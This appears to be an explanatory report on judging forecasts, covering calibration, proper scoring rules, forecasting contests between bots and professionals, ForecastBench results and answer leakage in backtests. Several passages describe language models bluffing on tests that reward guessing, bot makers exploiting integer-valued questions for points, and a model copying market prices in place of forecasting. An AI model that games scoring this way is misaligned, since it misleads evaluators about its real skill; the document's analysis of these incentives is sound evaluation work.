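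Narrow groups exaggerate miscalibration because each contains few forecasts. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives ten unrelated events a 70% chance, the share that happens will typically differ from 70% by about 14 points through luck alone. With 100 events, the typical difference is about 5 points. Wide groups can hide miscalibration because forecasts that are too high can cancel out forecasts that are too low. A calibration figure is hard to interpret without the number of questions and the width of the groups.

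### How to look calibrated without knowing much

A forecaster who answers every question with the base rate is perfectly calibrated, so an organisation that chose forecasters by calibration alone might hire that person. Scoring only calibration also gives better-informed people a reason to misreport their beliefs.

Suppose a forecaster gave ten events a 90% chance and only six happened. The forecaster can make their calibration look perfect by also giving 90% to 30 events that are practically certain. If all 30 happen, 36 of the 40 events given 90% will have happened. Under the Brier score, each of those 30 understated forecasts would receive a penalty about 0.01 higher than an honest forecast near 100%, and the earlier misses would still count in full.

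Errors can also cancel by accident. Michael Gilead's group at Tel Aviv University found signs of this in the largest recent study of calibration, published in October 2026 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). The study covers 1,014,122 forecasts over ten years from the prediction markets Polymarket, Kalshi and Manifold and from Metaculus. Its main result, as the economist Alex Tabarrok summarised it in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (2026), was that events given a probability of p% happened about p% of the time.

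A forecaster with the same calibration but better discrimination could easily do better. The study also found that the platforms' probabilities were systematically too high for military conflict, international relations and technology, and too low for elections, according to a Russian-language news report, NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026).

An average can hide such errors. Suppose a platform gives a 30% chance to each of 500 events in wars and 500 in elections. If 100 of the war events and 200 of the election events happen, 30% of all the events have happened, and the platform looks perfectly calibrated. But its forecasts were too high for wars, where 20% of the events happened, and too low for elections, where 40% did. A defence ministry that trusted the war forecasts because of the platform's overall record would consistently overestimate the danger.

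Whether such an error is an overestimate or an underestimate depends partly on how the question is worded. A platform that puts the chance of a war at 30% instead of 20% also puts the chance of peace at 70% instead of 80%, so the same error would be an underestimate if the question asked about peace. The finding about conflict is most useful for the usual kind of question, which asks whether something will happen.

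An early version of the study, *The knowability of the future*, reported that good calibration appeared early, while information was still scarce, and suggested on that basis that the future may be knowable earlier than people often assume. Calibration can't show that by itself, because a platform that forecast only base rates would also be well calibrated from the start. Discrimination is better evidence of knowledge, and NEWSru.co.il reports that it accounted for most of the improvement as events drew nearer. The abstract of the published version, which Tabarrok quotes, makes only the more cautious claim that the combined forecasts contain meaningful information about uncertainty.

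A good overall record can also hide poor forecasts on one subject. Dudley and Magdaleno report in *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting* (2026) that markets did worse on epidemics than simple rules did. They point out that traders in these markets are self-selected and typically lack expertise in epidemiology.

Checking calibration subject by subject would expose such problems, but it takes many questions. Liptay and colleagues' test of AI systems had about 1,400. Splitting those evenly across 12 subjects and ten probability bands would leave about 12 questions in each combination. With so few, luck alone would typically produce gaps of about 13 percentage points between forecasts and results in the 70% band. It is more practical to compare the average forecast in each subject with the share of events that happened. This would catch the invented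 platform's errors about wars and elections, but it could miss a forecaster whose high probabilities were too high and whose low ones were too low, because those errors can cancel out in the average.

### Intervals and whole distributions

Many forecasts of quantities, such as next year's inflation, come as intervals. Researchers can test these by counting how often the intervals contain the outcome, as they did with the finance chiefs. Like a calibration measure, this test can expose overprecision but is easy to cheat. A forecaster asked for ten 80% intervals could make eight so wide that they are sure to contain the outcome and two too narrow to contain it, and so reach exactly 80% without knowing anything about the quantities.

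The *interval score* prevents this by penalizing width as well as misses. For an 80% interval, the score is the width plus ten times the distance by which the outcome falls outside. An inflation forecast of 2% to 4% scores 2 if inflation turns out to be 3%, and 2 + 10 = 12 if it turns out to be 5%. The multiplier is 2 divided by the share of outcomes that should fall outside the interval, so it rises with the confidence the forecaster claims, reaching 20 for a 90% interval.

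If inflation follows a bell curve around 3% with a standard deviation of one point, the honest 80% interval runs from about 1.7% to 4.3% and scores 3.5 on average, where lower is better. An interval half as wide looks more expert, but it would contain inflation only 48% of the time and score 4.4 on average, about a quarter worse.

A forecaster can also give a whole distribution, with a probability for every possible range of inflation. The *continuous ranked probability score* treats this as many yes-or-no forecasts of whether inflation will be below each possible threshold. It adds up the squared errors of those forecasts, which extends the Brier score to quantities. Honest distributions again do best on average.

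A score can be called a Brier score and still lack these properties. Yuan and colleagues evaluate language models on yes-or-no questions with a "modified" Brier score, which compares the model's confidence with a target derived from Metaculus forecasters rather than with the outcome. A model that was rightly more confident than the crowd would score worse. Their formula also never sets the target above 73%, even if the crowd was certain of the correct answer, so well-founded confidence of 95% counts as overconfidence.

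### Tests that pay models to guess

Developers usually test language models by counting right answers. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that this teaches models to bluff. A right answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, so any guess with some chance of being right scores better on average than admitting ignorance.

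"Why Language Models Hallucinate" describes a model that was asked for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. A random date would be right about once in 365 tries, so on a test that counts only right answers, guessing would still score higher on average than not answering.

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth used a language model to grade answers on a scale, and they suspect it might score an honest "I don't know" below a passable answer containing invented facts.

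"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence threshold, t, in the instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. A correct answer earns one point, and declining to answer earns zero. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses three points. (The paper gives the penalty as two in this case, which doesn't match its formula.) A model that is 75% sure can expect to gain 0.75 points and lose 0.25 × 3 = 0.75, so it breaks even. If it is less sure, it should decline to answer.

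Suppose two models can each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly and have a 25% chance of guessing right on each of the other 40. One answers "I don't know" to those 40, while the other guesses and gets ten of them right.

| Grading | Admits ignorance | Guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 60 | 70 |
| Three-point penalty for wrong answers | 60 | −20 |

Some school exams have used penalties like this, including earlier versions of the American SAT. The scheme is cruder than a proper score for probabilities because it shows only whether the model's confidence was above or below the threshold. A model that is 76% sure gets the same score as one that is 99% sure. Kalai and colleagues suggest comparing results at several thresholds, which recovers some of the missing detail. They prefer thresholds to stated probabilities partly because people would find it odd to read that a model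 is 1/365 certain of a birthday. But readers of a forecast want a probability, so a test of AI forecasting systems can use the Brier or log score directly.

### Training a model on a proper score

Kalai and colleagues' argument is mainly theoretical. An experiment by Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, tested what happens when developers change the reward during training. The model gives an answer and a probability that the answer is right. Ordinary training rewards it with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever the probability. Damani and colleagues subtracted the squared error of the probability:

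Reward = 1 − (1 − stated confidence)² if the answer is right

Reward = 0 − (stated confidence)² if the answer is wrong

A wrong answer given with 100% confidence now earns −1, while the same answer with 10% confidence earns −0.01. A model that deliberately gives an absurd answer with 0% confidence gets a perfect Brier score but a total reward of 0. If a model instead states its real confidence in an answer that has a chance p of being right, it earns an average of p for correctness and loses an average of p(1 − p) on the Brier score, which leaves p². That is always more than 0 and rises with p, so the model does best by giving its most probable answer and stating its real confidence.

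The log score would not work here because it can reward deliberate errors. Suppose a model's best answer has a 50% chance of being right. If the model gives that answer and reports 50% confidence, it gains an average of 0.5 for correctness but loses 0.69 on the log score, for a total of −0.19. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would score 0, which is higher. On these figures, deliberate errors score better whenever the best available answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right. The problem arises only because the model chooses which answer to give. In a yes-or-no forecast, someone else has chosen the event, so neither score rewards deliberate errors.

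Damani and colleagues trained a small model, with seven billion parameters, on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from many of the questions so that the model would often lack the facts it needed. They then tested it on similar questions and on six other question sets. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of right answers.

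| Training | Right answers | Brier score | Calibration error | Calibration error on other question sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, with a second model to judge confidence | 63.0% | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Reward with Brier score | 62.1% | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

With the right-or-wrong reward, the model got 37% of the answers wrong and had a Brier score of 0.37, the score it would have got by claiming 100% confidence every time. Its Brier score also equaled its error rate on the other question sets. This ordinary training had made the model far more accurate but didn't reward it for expressing doubt. The Brier-based reward removed nearly all the false certainty on familiar questions and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

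Murphy's split shows that most of the improvement in the second result, from a Brier score of 0.37 to 0.21, came from the model no longer expressing certainty. A model that was right 62.1% of the time and always stated 62% confidence would score about 0.24, so the trained model was only slightly better than that at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. Using a second model to judge confidence worked almost as well, but it requires running two models.

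*RL-ARC* (2026) follows Damani and colleagues in subtracting a Brier penalty from the reward for a right answer, and it also uses the confidence the model expresses during its reasoning.

Developers can apply the method to forecasting more simply, because a yes-or-no question needs no separate reward for correctness. Once the question resolves, the Brier score of the stated probability can be the whole reward. However, the calibration may not carry over to new subjects. The model trained with the Brier score was out by only three points on average on questions like those in its training, but it was still out by 21 on other question sets.

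## How can a contest reward overconfidence even with a sound scoring rule?

Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters get the best average score they can expect by reporting the probabilities they believe. But many contests give the prize to whoever ranks first, and a forecaster can sometimes improve their chance of ranking first by reporting probabilities more extreme than they believe.

### A bold entrant against an honest one

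Suppose every event in a contest has a 60% chance of happening. An honest entrant says 60% each time and a bold one says 90%. Their expected Brier scores are 0.24 and 0.33, so the bold entrant is the worse forecaster. But if the contest has only one question, the bold entrant wins whenever the event happens, which is 60% of the time, with a score of 0.01 against the honest entrant's 0.16.

More questions usually remove this advantage. The bold entrant gets the better score only if more than 75% of the events happen, because 75% is halfway between the two forecasts. With 20 unrelated questions, at least 16 of the events must happen, and the chance of that is about 5%.

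The chance goes back up to 60% if all 20 questions depend on the same cause. For example, the questions might be whether each of 20 lenders will cut its mortgage rates, when every lender will follow the central bank. Either all 20 cuts happen or none does, so the contest effectively has one question.

| Contest | Bold entrant's chance of beating the honest one |
|---|---|
| 1 question | 60% |
| 20 unrelated questions | 5% |
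| 100 unrelated questions | Less than 0.1% |
| 20 questions with one cause | 60% |

Even a 5% chance of winning can be attractive in a large contest. If 99 honest entrants all say 60%, each has about a 1% chance of winning the 20-question contest, so the exaggerator is the most likely to win despite being the worst forecaster of the 100. Someone who exaggerated less and said 70% would have a 25% chance of winning, since they would need only 14 or more events to happen, and would add only 0.01 to their expected Brier score. Real entrants don't all give the same forecast, so these figures overstate the advantage, but they show why a big contest needs many unrelated questions.

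### Do forecasters really play to win?

Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007) modelled two forecasters predicting one event, each of whom wants both a good score and a bonus for beating the other. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) summarises the result: forecasters who care about their rank typically report more extreme probabilities than they believe.

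Witkowski and colleagues give an example with two forecasters, one who believes an event has an 80% chance and one who believes it has a 90% chance. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which the first thinks has a 20% chance. By reporting 95% instead, the first would win if the event does happen, which the first thinks has an 80% chance. The second then has a reason to go above 95%. If both care only about the prize, they keep raising their forecasts until both report 100%, though neither believes the event is certain.

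Some contest winners have described doing something similar. Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest on Kaggle, a data-science website, to predict US college basketball games. Landgraf modelled the other entrants' likely submissions as well as the games, then looked for the submission with the best chance of finishing in the top five. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) quotes the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who set out to "maximize my probability of winning" rather than the accuracy of each answer. This winner preferred forecasts that few rivals were likely to submit, since an accurate forecast gives little advantage if many others have made it too.

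Witkowski and colleagues point out that such tactics harm organisers in two ways. The forecasts are less honest, and entrants spend time studying their rivals that they could have spent studying the events.

The incentive doesn't always cause much overconfidence. Participants in the Good Judgment Project had a reason to aim for a high rank, since superforecasters got a paid trip to a conference, yet they were overconfident by only about three percentage points. Exaggeration was probably a poor strategy because there were hundreds of questions on different subjects and an entrant didn't need to come first to become a superforecaster.

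### When one event decides many answers

Related questions are common in tests of AI forecasting systems. Paleka and colleagues imagine a system in September 2024 that must forecast US politics in 2025. Many answers depend on who wins the presidential election in November. An honest system would estimate each probability under both possible winners and average them. A system that assumed one winner would do very well on the whole set if that candidate won and very badly otherwise.

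They illustrate the problem with a hidden coin toss that decides whether every event in a long series has a two-thirds or a one-third chance of happening. Nobody sees the coin, so the honest forecast for each event is 50%. The table shows the average log score, where lower is better.

| Forecast for every event | If the true chance is 2/3 | If the true chance is 1/3 | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
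| 67% | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| 33% | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The honest forecaster has the best expected score but will almost always finish second in a long contest, behind whichever gambler guessed the coin correctly. Adding questions makes this more certain, because they all depend on the same coin.

A contest can reward overconfidence even when nobody gambles deliberately. If developers test many systems that lean in different directions, the one whose lean happens to match events in that period will rank first and look more skilled than it is. A developer who then keeps that version has selected for overconfidence. Paleka and colleagues say it is unclear whether current models make such bets, because the models' answers to related questions are not very consistent.

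They recommend testing systems over several separate periods, each with a different starting date. Changing only the dates on which questions resolve isn't enough, because the same election could still be undecided at the start of every test.

Human forecasters' results need the same caution. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' forecasts, compared them with prices on the prediction market Polymarket for 16 US Senate races in November 2026 (*Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races*, 2026). It reported a Brier score of 0.086 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for Polymarket, assuming that the Democrat won an undecided race in Alaska. The superforecasters had been more confident than the market that Democrats would win in Iowa, Kansas, Michigan and Ohio, and all four did. Those races account for about four fifths of the superforecasters' lead. Their success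 there may reflect four good judgments or one correct view of the national mood.

### Drawing lots for the prize

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a fixed rule for choosing the winner can always make honesty strictly the best strategy. Such a contest has only a limited number of possible winners, while a forecaster can report any of infinitely many probabilities, so some dishonest reports must do just as well as the honest one. Their solution is a lottery in which better forecasts earn a better chance of the prize. For two entrants and one question, the chance is:

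Chance of winning = 0.5 + 0.5 × (rival's Brier score − own Brier score)

An entrant can't change the rival's score, so they maximize their chance of the prize by getting the best expected Brier score, which means forecasting honestly. In the 60% example, the bold entrant's chance of the prize is 57.5% if the event happens and 27.5% if it doesn't, or 45.5% on average. Switching to an honest 60% would raise it to 50%.

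The drawback of the lottery is that the better forecaster wins only 54.5% of the time. Witkowski and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, no truthful contest between two people on one question can do better. With more entrants, the lottery compares each person's score with the average of the others. In a field of 100, even a perfect forecaster has at most a 2% chance of winning the prize on a single question.

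A version for many questions holds a separate lottery on each and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of questions grows, the best forecaster's chance of winning slowly approaches certainty. Over 20 unrelated questions, the honest entrant would win about 65% of the time, counting ties as half a win, compared with about 91% if the prize went to the entrant with the best total Brier score. This version also guarantees honesty only if forecasters believe the outcomes are independent, so it doesn't solve the mortgage-rate problem.

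Organisers could instead pay everyone according to their score, but one large prize attracts more publicity than many small payments and is easier to administer. Witkowski and colleagues cite a theoretical result that a simple average of exaggerated forecasts can be more accurate than an average of honest ones, presumably because averages tend to stay too close to 50%. But they argue that better ways of combining forecasts already correct for this and can use honest reports.

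### Metaculus's contest between bots and professionals

Metaculus runs a series of AI forecasting contests called FutureEval, with a $50,000 prize pool each season. Wilson (2026), in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, describes the spring contest, in which 173 bots answered questions on subjects from elections to petrol prices. After Metaculus removed questions with problems, 297 remained, and ten professional forecasters also answered 99 of those.

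The professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it with one another. The bots forecast during the last 90 minutes of that period. Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts so that the bots couldn't copy them.

Metaculus then compared a team of ten bots with the team of professionals. It chose the bots by their results on questions the professionals had not answered, because choosing them by their results on the shared questions would have favoured bots that had been lucky on those questions. For a yes-or-no question, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts, which limits the influence of any one bot's extreme forecast.

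If the event happens, the bot team's score is:

Head-to-head score = 100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

If the event doesn't happen, the formula uses the probabilities that the teams gave to "no". A score of zero means that the teams did equally well. Suppose the bots give the event a 70% chance and the professionals give it 60%. The bots score 15.4 if it happens and −28.8 if it doesn't.

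In spring 2026, the bots averaged −1.25, which is like giving 59.3% to an outcome the professionals gave 60%. The 95% interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so the professionals may have been nearly five points better or the bots more than two points better. The professionals had the better forecast on 64% of the questions, but the bots won many of theirs by larger margins.

The summer result of −0.26 is closer to zero but less precise. Its p-value of 0.935 implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, so the interval would run from roughly −6.5 to 6. Wilson found no significant change between the two seasons (p = 0.784). Both contests rule out a lead near the 20 points the professionals had in spring 2025, though neither shows that the teams are exactly equal.

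Making the team larger did not help the bots. In the summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, presumably because the weak bots outvoted the strong ones.

### Why Metaculus adds up the scores

Metaculus ranks individual bots by the sum of their scores across questions, not by their average. Each score measures how much better or worse a forecast was than those of the other participants, with zero meaning average accuracy. A bot that answers only a few questions can get a high average by luck. In the spring, two bots had top-five averages but finished 41st and 21st because they had answered only 51 and 137 of the 297 questions. Adding up the scores encourages bot makers to answer more questions, which also makes the results more reliable.

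The disadvantage is that a ranking by total score depends on how many questions an entrant answers as well as on accuracy. On the questions that people and bots shared in the spring, nine of the ten professionals ranked above every bot. But a bot called Preseen-Chestnut answered only 71 of the 99 questions and came 15th. By average score, it would have been fifth among the 20 highest-ranked entrants, although the interval around its average was so wide that this could easily be luck. In the summer, only four professionals ranked above every bot.

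Participation matters even more in the Metaculus Cup, where members of the public compete with bots. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that a bot run by Metaculus ranked 33rd of 1,130 people in the spring 2026 Cup, in the top 3%. It also ranked 33rd among the 54 people who had answered more than three quarters of the questions, below the middle of that group.

In its bot contest, Metaculus also gives less weight to some questions whose outcomes may be related, which reduces the gain from betting on one shared cause. Boldness doesn't appear to have helped there, since the bots that pushed their forecasts closer to 0% or 100% did no better than the rest.

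Some bot makers found a different way to gain points without forecasting better. On questions whose answers had to be whole numbers, such as aircraft deliveries, they raised their scores by putting all their probability on whole numbers. People using the website couldn't do the same because they had to draw their forecasts by hand. Metaculus now converts such questions to a format that accepts only whole numbers.

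The contest's nearly 300 questions were too few to identify the best of the top bots. The top ten had average scores from 13.2 to 18.9, with intervals about 8.5 points wide, so luck probably had a large effect on their ranking.

### How many questions separate two close forecasters?

The number depends on how far apart the forecasters are and how much the difference between their scores varies from question to question. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% level of significance, a test needs roughly:

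Questions = 7.85 × (standard deviation of the difference / average difference)²

The table applies this to the contest in which every event has a 60% chance and the honest entrant says 60%.

| The other entrant says | Average difference in Brier score | Standard deviation | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.29 | About 85 |
| 70% | 0.01 | 0.10 | About 750 |
| 65% | 0.0025 | 0.05 | About 3,000 |

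A contest can therefore expose gross exaggeration in one season, but mild exaggeration could take years to detect. Halving the gap between the two forecasts also halves the average score difference relative to its standard deviation, so detecting that difference takes four times as many questions.

In FutureEval's spring contest, the width of the interval implies a standard deviation of about 18 points in the head-to-head score. Confirming a true gap of 1.25 points would therefore take about 1,650 questions. At 99 questions a season and three seasons a year, that would take more than five years, and by then nobody would be using the same bots. Confirming a gap of five points would take only about 100 questions, so one season is enough to detect a difference that large.

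These figures assume that the questions are unrelated. If 100 questions come in groups of five, and the score differences within each group have a correlation of 0.5, the 100 questions provide about as much information as 33 unrelated ones.

It also helps if both forecasters answer the same questions, as they do in FutureEval, because a surprising event then lowers both scores. Comparing forecasters who answered different questions, as ForecastBench does, requires estimating how hard each set was, which adds another source of error.

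### Have AI systems caught up on ForecastBench?

Each round of ForecastBench has 500 questions. Half are market questions, which come from prediction platforms. The other half are dataset questions, which a program creates by filling in templates from public databases. An example might be whether a company's share price will be higher on one date than on another. The two kinds count equally toward a system's overall score.

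In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. A test for a difference between the leading system, from Cassi AI, and the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41, compared with 0.14 to 0.16 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions. On a preliminary table covering only dataset questions, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters.

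A p-value of 0.14 is too high to establish a difference, but it doesn't rule one out. The Institute said the results fit parity better than an AI lead and could shift as more questions resolved. It also warned that it had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison relied on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable with time.

Good Judgment replied a week later. The company has a commercial interest in superforecasters staying ahead, but most of its objections concern the design of the test, which anyone can check.

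Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* criticises the Forecasting Research Institute for comparing improving AI systems with an old snapshot of people who worked largely alone and seldom updated their forecasts. In the Good Judgment Project, teams were considerably more accurate than individuals. According to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, about eight superforecasters answered each question, while even a basic job for a client uses at least 16, who can update their forecasts. The results therefore don't show that AI has matched superforecasters at their best. But the comparison may also have favoured the people. A reader of the Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* objected that it set a single AI model against the median of a crowd, which is usually more accurate than its members. This matters less for Cassi's system, which combines several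 models.

The more entries a contest has, the more likely it is that a weaker one will win by luck. The Institute tests new systems every two weeks, and Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a forecaster who expected that one would eventually beat the human score "by chance". Suppose 100 systems are all slightly worse than the superforecasters and each has a 2% chance of ranking above them. If luck affected each system separately, at least one would rank above them 87% of the time. The true figure would be lower because systems that answer the same questions share some of their luck. Luck is a good reason to distrust a single narrow win, but it is a less convincing explanation for several developers' systems all coming close.

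*The mix of questions.* Good Judgment objects that the dataset questions suit AI because they have long records and clear base rates. Developers also now know the templates, which the superforecasters didn't know in 2024. Some market questions are similar, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Clients more often ask about new situations with little data. This objection limits what we can conclude from the results about such questions, but it doesn't show that AI is worse at them.

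Good Judgment also pointed out that Metaculus's professionals had beaten the bots in every contest "by a large margin". The spring and summer results, which came out later, have made that argument out of date.

Another of its examples has the weakness of a one-question contest. The Financial Times compared an AI system, market prices and superforecasters on the US central bank's interest-rate decisions. By Good Judgment's account, the AI did as well as the market and the superforecasters did better. In September 2025, the superforecasters gave a rate cut a 100% chance when market prices implied a chance in the low 90s, and the bank cut rates. On a single decision, whoever gives the likely outcome the highest probability wins if it occurs, so this win is weak evidence that 100% was justified.

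The Metaculus Cup avoids the problem of an old baseline because people and AI systems answer the same current questions. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI systems held five of the top ten places in the summer Cup on August 20, 2026. De Neufville, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, had written a year earlier that the best language models couldn't compete with the best people, but now considers them close.

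The Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but no results had appeared by early December. In November, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) still cited the July results in concluding that AI systems equal or beat the best people on traditional forecasting questions.

### Did the entrants beat the price they were shown?

A system can do well on market questions by copying the market price instead of forecasting. ForecastBench gives its entrants each question's market price from ten days before their forecasts are due. Good Judgment cites an earlier finding that GPT-4.5 had copied many of these prices. Its forecasts correlated with them at 0.994, and on 26 of 122 questions it submitted the exact market price. The superforecasters also saw the prices, and some mentioned them in their rationales.

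A fairer question is therefore how much a forecaster adds to the price. A pseudonymous analyst, Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated what someone would score by copying it. ForecastBench reports results on a scale called the Brier Index:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

Higher is better, and always saying 50% gives 50. The table shows scores on market questions in August 2026, after ForecastBench's adjustment for difficulty.

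| Forecaster | Brier Index |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own simple models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who copied the price shown | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters' median | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's leading system | 76.6 |

Giving the simple models the price improved their forecasts greatly, but copying the price unchanged would have scored better. About three quarters of the entries on the main leaderboard scored no better than a forecaster that copied the price.

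Dominus also ran a stricter test on 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions. For each question, the test subtracts the market's squared error from the entry's, so a negative average means the entry beat the market. It then draws random samples from the entry's questions 2,000 times to estimate how much that average could vary by chance. With so many tests, some entries would appear to beat the market by chance, so Dominus corrected for the number of tests. After the correction, 442 entries were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better.

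This test is a little harsher than it sounds because it uses the market price on the day forecasts were due, which was ten days newer than the price in the prompt and more accurate (a Brier score of 0.077 against 0.084). Some of the 442 may therefore have matched the price they saw. Systems with a search tool could have looked up the newer price, but the superforecasters and simple models did not necessarily do so.

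Before the correction, only Cassi's system (by 0.022) and the superforecasters (by 0.017) clearly beat the market. Dominus argues that the correction is unnecessary for these two because other people had named them before the test. That defence is weaker for Cassi's system, since the Institute had named it for its high scores on many of the same questions. The difference between the two is also tiny compared with the uncertainty in either result. The superforecasters' figure comes from only 57 resolved questions, yet they make up half of the superforecasters' overall score.

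The Brier Index is unsuitable for tracking a forecaster over time. Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although their forecasts had not changed. ForecastBench calculates the index from the average difficulty of all its market questions, and the newer questions were harder. Readers can therefore compare entries only by their scores on the same day.

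Paleka and colleagues recommend giving systems the market price openly and measuring only how much they improve on it. They also suggest live trading as a final test, since a trader makes money only by being more accurate than the price. One founder of an AI forecasting company told Alexander that his system had turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months. If every bet had been fair, the chance of this would have been at most about one in 57,000, so luck alone is unlikely to explain such a result for any one trader. But Kalshi has many traders, and the lucky ones are more likely to talk about their results. Profits can also come from reacting to news faster than others, which is a different skill from forecasting well a month ahead.

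### When the test contains the answer

Live contests take months, so developers often use *backtests*, in which a system forecasts past events using only information available before they happened. Answers can leak into these tests in several ways.

Some questions in a backtest can be answered just from the fact that they were included. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. A researcher running a backtest in 2025 can include it because her death settled the answer. But a system that knows it is being tested in 2025 can work out the answer without knowing that she died, because she would have turned 100 in 2026 and the question could not yet have resolved "yes". Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published test had resolved early in this way, and at least 10% in another were trivial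 for a similar reason.

Questions that researchers write from old news stories have a related problem, because newspapers report what happened far more often than what didn't. One such question asked whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask this beforehand, so a forecaster can guess that the answer is yes. Paleka and colleagues trained a small language model from 2021 on questions like these, without giving it any news. It chose the right answer from four options up to 80% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

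Search tools can leak answers even when researchers restrict them to old pages. A page about the Japanese group Nihon Hidankyo was dated January 2024 but mentioned its Nobel Peace Prize, which the committee announced that October. The choice and ranking of pages can also reflect later events, even if every page is old. A search for "Wuhan" limited to the period before December 2018 gave prominent results about the city's Institute of Virology, which became world-famous only during the COVID-19 pandemic.

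The model's training data may also extend past the date its developer states. GPT-4o's training data officially ended in October 2023, and the model normally answered that it had no information about later events. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its data ended in November, it gave the correct date of a meeting that month between the US and Chinese presidents. They note that this could have been a guess, because in October newspapers were already discussing a November visit.

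A few leaked answers can matter a lot in a close contest. If leaks give a system the answers to 10% of the questions, its average Brier score improves from 0.20 to 0.18. That improvement is larger than the superforecasters' advantage over the market on ForecastBench.

Mistakes in the recorded answers instead reward caution. Paleka and colleagues analyze the log score when the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. They calculate that if 2% of the recorded answers are wrong, a forecaster who knows every true probability would get a better average score by never going below about 4% or above 96%. A 2% error rate is realistic, since checks on one set of automatically resolved questions found rates of 1% to 5%.

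To prevent leaks, Paleka and colleagues suggest using only questions whose answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test, whatever it turned out to be. They also recommend searching a fixed collection of reliably dated pages, and choosing events that happened after the model's release or at least a few months after its stated training cutoff. These precautions leave fewer questions. Developers now release models sooner after their training data ends and replace them sooner, so a careful backtest of a current model can cover only a short period and provides little evidence about forecasts a year or more ahead.

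## How can a forecast be judged before its outcome is known?

Contests and backtests need outcomes, so they can't yet show whether a forecast for 2040 is good. Tetlock and colleagues waited up to 25 years to score some of their experts. A vague forecast may never get a score, because people can disagree about what it predicted. A forecast that depends on a condition, such as a change of government, can't be scored if the condition is never met. In all these cases, readers have little except the rationale to judge by, so a good story and confident wording influence them most.

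### How probable is "probable"?

In March 1951, American intelligence agencies warned that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, a State Department official asked Sherman Kent, who had worked on the estimate, what odds the phrase stood for. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent recalls answering about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had approved the sentence. They had all agreed to the phrase, but the odds they gave ranged from 20% to 80%.

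Kent and a colleague responded with a chart that tied a few phrases to numbers:

| Phrase | Chance | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | 87–99% |
| Probable | 75% | 63–87% |
| Chances about even | 50% | 40–60% |
| Probably not | 30% | 20–40% |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | 2–12% |

They kept "possible" for events whose odds nobody could estimate, and banned additions such as "serious" or "distinct". The agencies never adopted the chart as a fixed vocabulary. Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called the "poets", thought it gave language a false precision. Kent also saw problems with it himself. If something dangerous has a 30% chance of happening, calling it "improbable" makes it sound safer than it is. (A 15% chance has no phrase at all.)

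Vague wording in a forecast can lead to serious mistakes. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017) recounts an example from 1961, when the US military chiefs assessed the plan to invade Cuba at the Bay of Pigs. Among themselves, they put its chance of success at about 30%. They told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance of success", and he took this to mean that the odds were good.

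Readers still differ in how they interpret the same phrase. The epidemiologist Adam Kucharski set up an online quiz to find out what numbers people attach to 19 phrases, and more than 5,000 people took it. The table shows some of the results from Thimons (2026), in *Tidy Tuesday*. The last column leaves out the lowest tenth and the highest tenth of the answers.

| Phrase | Median answer | Middle 80% of answers |
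|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 95% | 90–99% |
| Likely | 75% | 60–85% |
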